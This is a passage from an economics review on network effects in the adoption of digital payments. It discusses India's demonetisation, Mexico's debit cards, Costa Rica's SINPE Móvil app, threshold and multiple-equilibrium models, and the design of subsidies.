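| | Actual shortage | Over within a month | Highest average adoption | Smaller and longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in profits from cash | 21.5% | 21.5% | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| Time for half the shortage to pass | 0.9 months | 0.3 months | 1.4 months | 1.9 months |
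| Fall needed to attract a merchant who expects no others | 14% | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Average rise in adoption (percentage points) | 6.4 | about 1 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Standard deviation across districts (percentage points) | 18.6 | – | 23.6 | 19.9 |

If the government had replaced the notes within a month, as it first intended, the same initial shortage would have had almost no lasting effect on adoption. A shortage half as severe but twice as long would have caused the same total loss of cash over time, and would have left long-run adoption about 20 percent higher than the actual shortage did.

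Crouzet and colleagues also say that the smaller, longer shortage spreads adoption more evenly across districts. Their detailed results support this only relative to average adoption. The standard deviation is slightly larger than for the actual shortage, but average adoption rises by more. The result is clearer in comparison with the shortage that produces the highest average. Making that shortage smaller and longer lowers average adoption by 1 point and the standard deviation by almost 4.

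A subsidy that temporarily made the wallet more profitable would have the same effect in this model as a fall in profits from cash. It would also do much less harm. Crouzet and colleagues cite an estimate that the cash shortage reduced India's output by about 3 percent, and they do not claim that the growth in digital payments justified this loss. Their model gives a reason to prefer moderate support that people expect to last over a large bonus that will soon end. The same reasoning applies to Dong and Wu's temporary payments to users of government bonds.

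### A million debit cards in Mexico

The Indian shortage affected nearly everyone, so it is hard to separate its direct effect on a person from the effect of other people's choices. In *Financial Technology Adoption*, Higgins (2024) studied a push that went to only one group. Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government gave debit cards to a million poor households. Small shops responded by installing card terminals. Card adoption then rose by 21 percent among other consumers, who had received nothing from the government.

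This is good evidence of a network effect between the two sides of a market. The new cardholders were poor households and the consumers who adopted cards after them were often richer, so similarity between the groups is a less obvious explanation than it is when friends adopt the same technology. Richer consumers moved 13 percent of their supermarket spending to small shops, whose sales and profits increased. The government had in effect paid one side of the market to join, as many platform owners do.

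Households could keep using the Mexican cards, however, so the cards were not a temporary push. The 21 percent rise shows that one group's adoption increased another's, but not that the market had crossed a threshold. If the government had later taken the cards back, researchers could have seen whether the shops kept their terminals.

Björkegren and Karaca found that people in Rwanda who ended up with handsets from a subsidy programme used them in much the same way as people who had paid the market price. The risk that subsidised goods will go unused therefore does not seem to have mattered much there.

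### Costa Rica's payment app

Costa Rica's central bank launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending small sums by phone, in May 2015. Over 60 percent of adults used it in 2021, and Araujo and colleagues put the share of people over 15 who actively used it in 2025 at more than 80 percent. This growth happened without a sudden shortage of cash. Alvarez and colleagues (2026) used the app to estimate how much people's own contacts influence them.

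The 2023 version of the article describes unusually detailed data. Voting records identified each adult's neighbours, employers' records identified their coworkers month by month, and the civil registry identified their relatives. The researchers could match these people to every transfer made on the app. Nearly three quarters of transfers in 2018 were between neighbours, coworkers or relatives, so these groups contain most of the people who matter to a user.

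People used the app more as more of their contacts joined. But shared circumstances could also explain this pattern, since coworkers have similar jobs and incomes, and neighbours may all hear about the app from the same bank. Alvarez and colleagues therefore looked at workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and then joined another firm. These workers' contacts changed suddenly for a reason unrelated to the app.

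Among workers who had not yet used the app, those whose new firm had a share of users 10 percentage points higher than their old firm's were about 3.5 points more likely to start using it within six months. Some of them may have just learned from their new colleagues that the app existed, so Alvarez and colleagues also looked at 1,554 workers who had used it before losing their jobs. These workers made roughly 10 percent more transfers if the share of users at their new firm was 10 points higher. Those who moved to a firm with fewer users made fewer transfers than before, which learning about the app would not explain.

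The workers chose their new employers, so people who expected to make many transfers might have preferred certain kinds of firm. Alvarez and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for wages, past use of the app and how heavily each firm's staff used it. Even so, their estimates are stronger evidence that contacts matter than that the country had a threshold.

### Several equilibria and a lasting subsidy

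The threshold in the Costa Rican study comes from the model. People pay once to join, and the benefit they get depends on their own needs and on the number of other users. In the simplest version, needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and do not change. As in Rohlfs's model, the least keen user just breaks even in equilibrium, so if a share *N* of people use the app,

(1 − *N*)(*a* + *bN*) = *p*.

Here *p* is the cost of joining, expressed as a yearly charge, *a* is the value of the app apart from its network, and *b* is the strength of the network effect. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, this is Rohlfs's equation, and when *p* is 0.16 its equilibria are at zero, 20 and 80 percent. If *a* is 0.2 instead, the keenest people join even if nobody else does, so the equilibrium at zero disappears and about 85 percent of people use the app. Several equilibria therefore exist only if the app has little value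 without other users.

In the full model, people's needs change at random, and many wait to join until their own needs grow or more people have joined. Adoption is therefore gradual even when everyone expects the app to succeed. Alvarez and colleagues prove that below a critical mass of users there is an equilibrium in which nobody else ever joins. This equilibrium no longer exists above the critical mass. Even below it, the network can still grow if people are optimistic, because a better equilibrium may be possible from the same starting point.

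Their optimal subsidy pays users for the benefit they give to one another. In the simple version with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.16, an extra user at the 80 percent equilibrium gives existing users a total benefit of 0.48 a year, three times the cost of joining. It is therefore worth paying even someone who has no use for the app to join. A temporary push past the 20 percent threshold would be enough to reach 80 percent adoption, where total gains would be 0.256 per head. Universal adoption would raise them to 0.34, but getting the last fifth of people to join would take an indefinite subsidy, since each new generation would need it too. In the model fitted to Costa Rica, the optimal subsidy also leads to universal adoption.

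The app's slow start does not show that Costa Rica was stuck in a bad equilibrium. In a 2017 central bank survey, only about 5 percent of adults knew about the app, so most people could not have been waiting for others to join. Alvarez and colleagues therefore added the spread of information to their model before fitting it to the data.

### Why similar pushes have different results

Whether a push reaches a threshold also depends on who lives in a place and what they already use. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, found that Indian businesses with younger customers had a stronger incentive to accept mobile payments, because older people were less willing to use them. Suppose a shop accepts an app if at least 30 percent of its customers would use it, and half of younger customers and a tenth of older ones would. The shop then accepts the app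 if 60 percent of its customers are young, because 34 percent would use it, but not if 40 percent are young, because only 26 percent would. Younger people who live among older ones lose the most from low adoption, and in the model young people as a group bear more than their share of the losses. Subsidizing both joining and each transaction would correct the problem.

An earlier technology can have a similar effect. Han and Wang (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging*, studied why some developing countries have overtaken richer ones in mobile payments. They conclude that rich countries' early success with cards slowed their adoption of mobile payments. Suppose that, compared with cash, cards are worth 6 to each person and mobile payments 8, and that switching to mobile costs 5. A cash user gains 3 by switching, but a card user loses 3, because mobile is worth only 2 more than cards.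 This example has no network effect, so when a poorer country overtakes a richer one, the cause is not necessarily a coordination failure. Network effects would widen the difference between cash and card users if shops with card terminals had less reason to accept mobile payments.

A push that succeeds can therefore make the next one harder. That may not be why Mexico's mobile payment system, CoDi, has few users, most of them with high incomes. *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, by Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, compares CoDi with SINPE Móvil and Brazil's Pix, both of which reached nearly all income groups within five years. It attributes their success to low costs for users, strong network effects, coordination among providers, and early efforts to make people aware of the service. The comparison covers only three countries, so it cannot show which of these factors mattered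 most.

Connecting existing networks also enlarges them. Casiano (2026), in *Interoperability, Payment Substitution, and Household Financial Fragility*, reports that when Peru linked its separate digital wallets, the effects were concentrated in districts that already had better internet and phone connections. This resembles the weaker response in remote Indian districts, but the better-connected parts of Peru also had more education and more formal businesses, so connectivity may not explain the whole difference. Some places may need a longer push, and in others no push will last until people have a phone signal.

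### One path or several equilibria

The Indian and Costa Rican studies both find strong complementarities but explain their effects differently. Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti use a model of the kind that Frankel, Pauzner and Burdzy developed, in which changing conditions leave only one possible path. In Alvarez and colleagues' model, the same starting point can lead to several outcomes, depending on what people expect. Neither study tests its model against the other kind. Crouzet and colleagues mention that a single equilibrium makes it easier to calculate what would have happened under a different policy. That is a good practical reason to use their model, but it is little evidence that adoption in India could have followed only one path.

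It is hard to tell from the Indian shortage which of the two theories is right. For the first two weeks, the shortage made the wallet worth having whatever other merchants did, so both theories predict that merchants would join. Growth could have continued afterwards because the number of users had passed a threshold, or because everyone had seen the same dramatic event and expected everyone else to keep the wallet.

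Researchers could test whether there are several equilibria or only one path by changing people's expectations without changing their payoffs. They could choose districts at random and publicise a genuine forecast for a new payment app, optimistic in some districts and pessimistic in others. If there are several equilibria, some districts that start with the same costs and number of users might end up with very different levels of adoption. If there is only one path, the forecasts should make no lasting difference, provided they contain no new information about the app itself.

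Cullen (2025) reports an experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. Researchers told half of the firms how many competitors had already adopted two advanced technologies. Most firms had underestimated adoption. Those that received the true figures raised their forecasts of what competitors would do and were more likely to plan to adopt robots, though there was no significant effect on plans for the other technology. This shows that firms' plans respond to their beliefs about other firms. But it does not show that there are several equilibria, because the current number of users also affects adoption when there is only one equilibrium path. Firms may also have inferred from the figures that robots were more profitable than they had thought.

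Better data on how much each person values a network would also help. In *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, Ryan and Tucker studied video calling inside a large multinational firm. They used the calls employees made after joining to separate the value of the service from employees' beliefs about its growth. They found that employees differed a lot in their costs and benefits, and that they preferred a diverse network. Rohlfs's assumption that users care only about the number of people on the network therefore does not hold even for the kind of service he had in mind.

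With such estimates, researchers could look for networks that stay empty when the single-path theory predicts growth. In the earlier example with a chance to switch every two years, the theory predicts that people will start joining an empty network at any net cost below 0.476. If a network with a net cost of 0.1 stayed empty for years, even though people knew about it and had many chances to join, pessimism would be a much more likely explanation. A credible public announcement might then be enough to start growth, whereas under the single-path theory costs or benefits would have to change.
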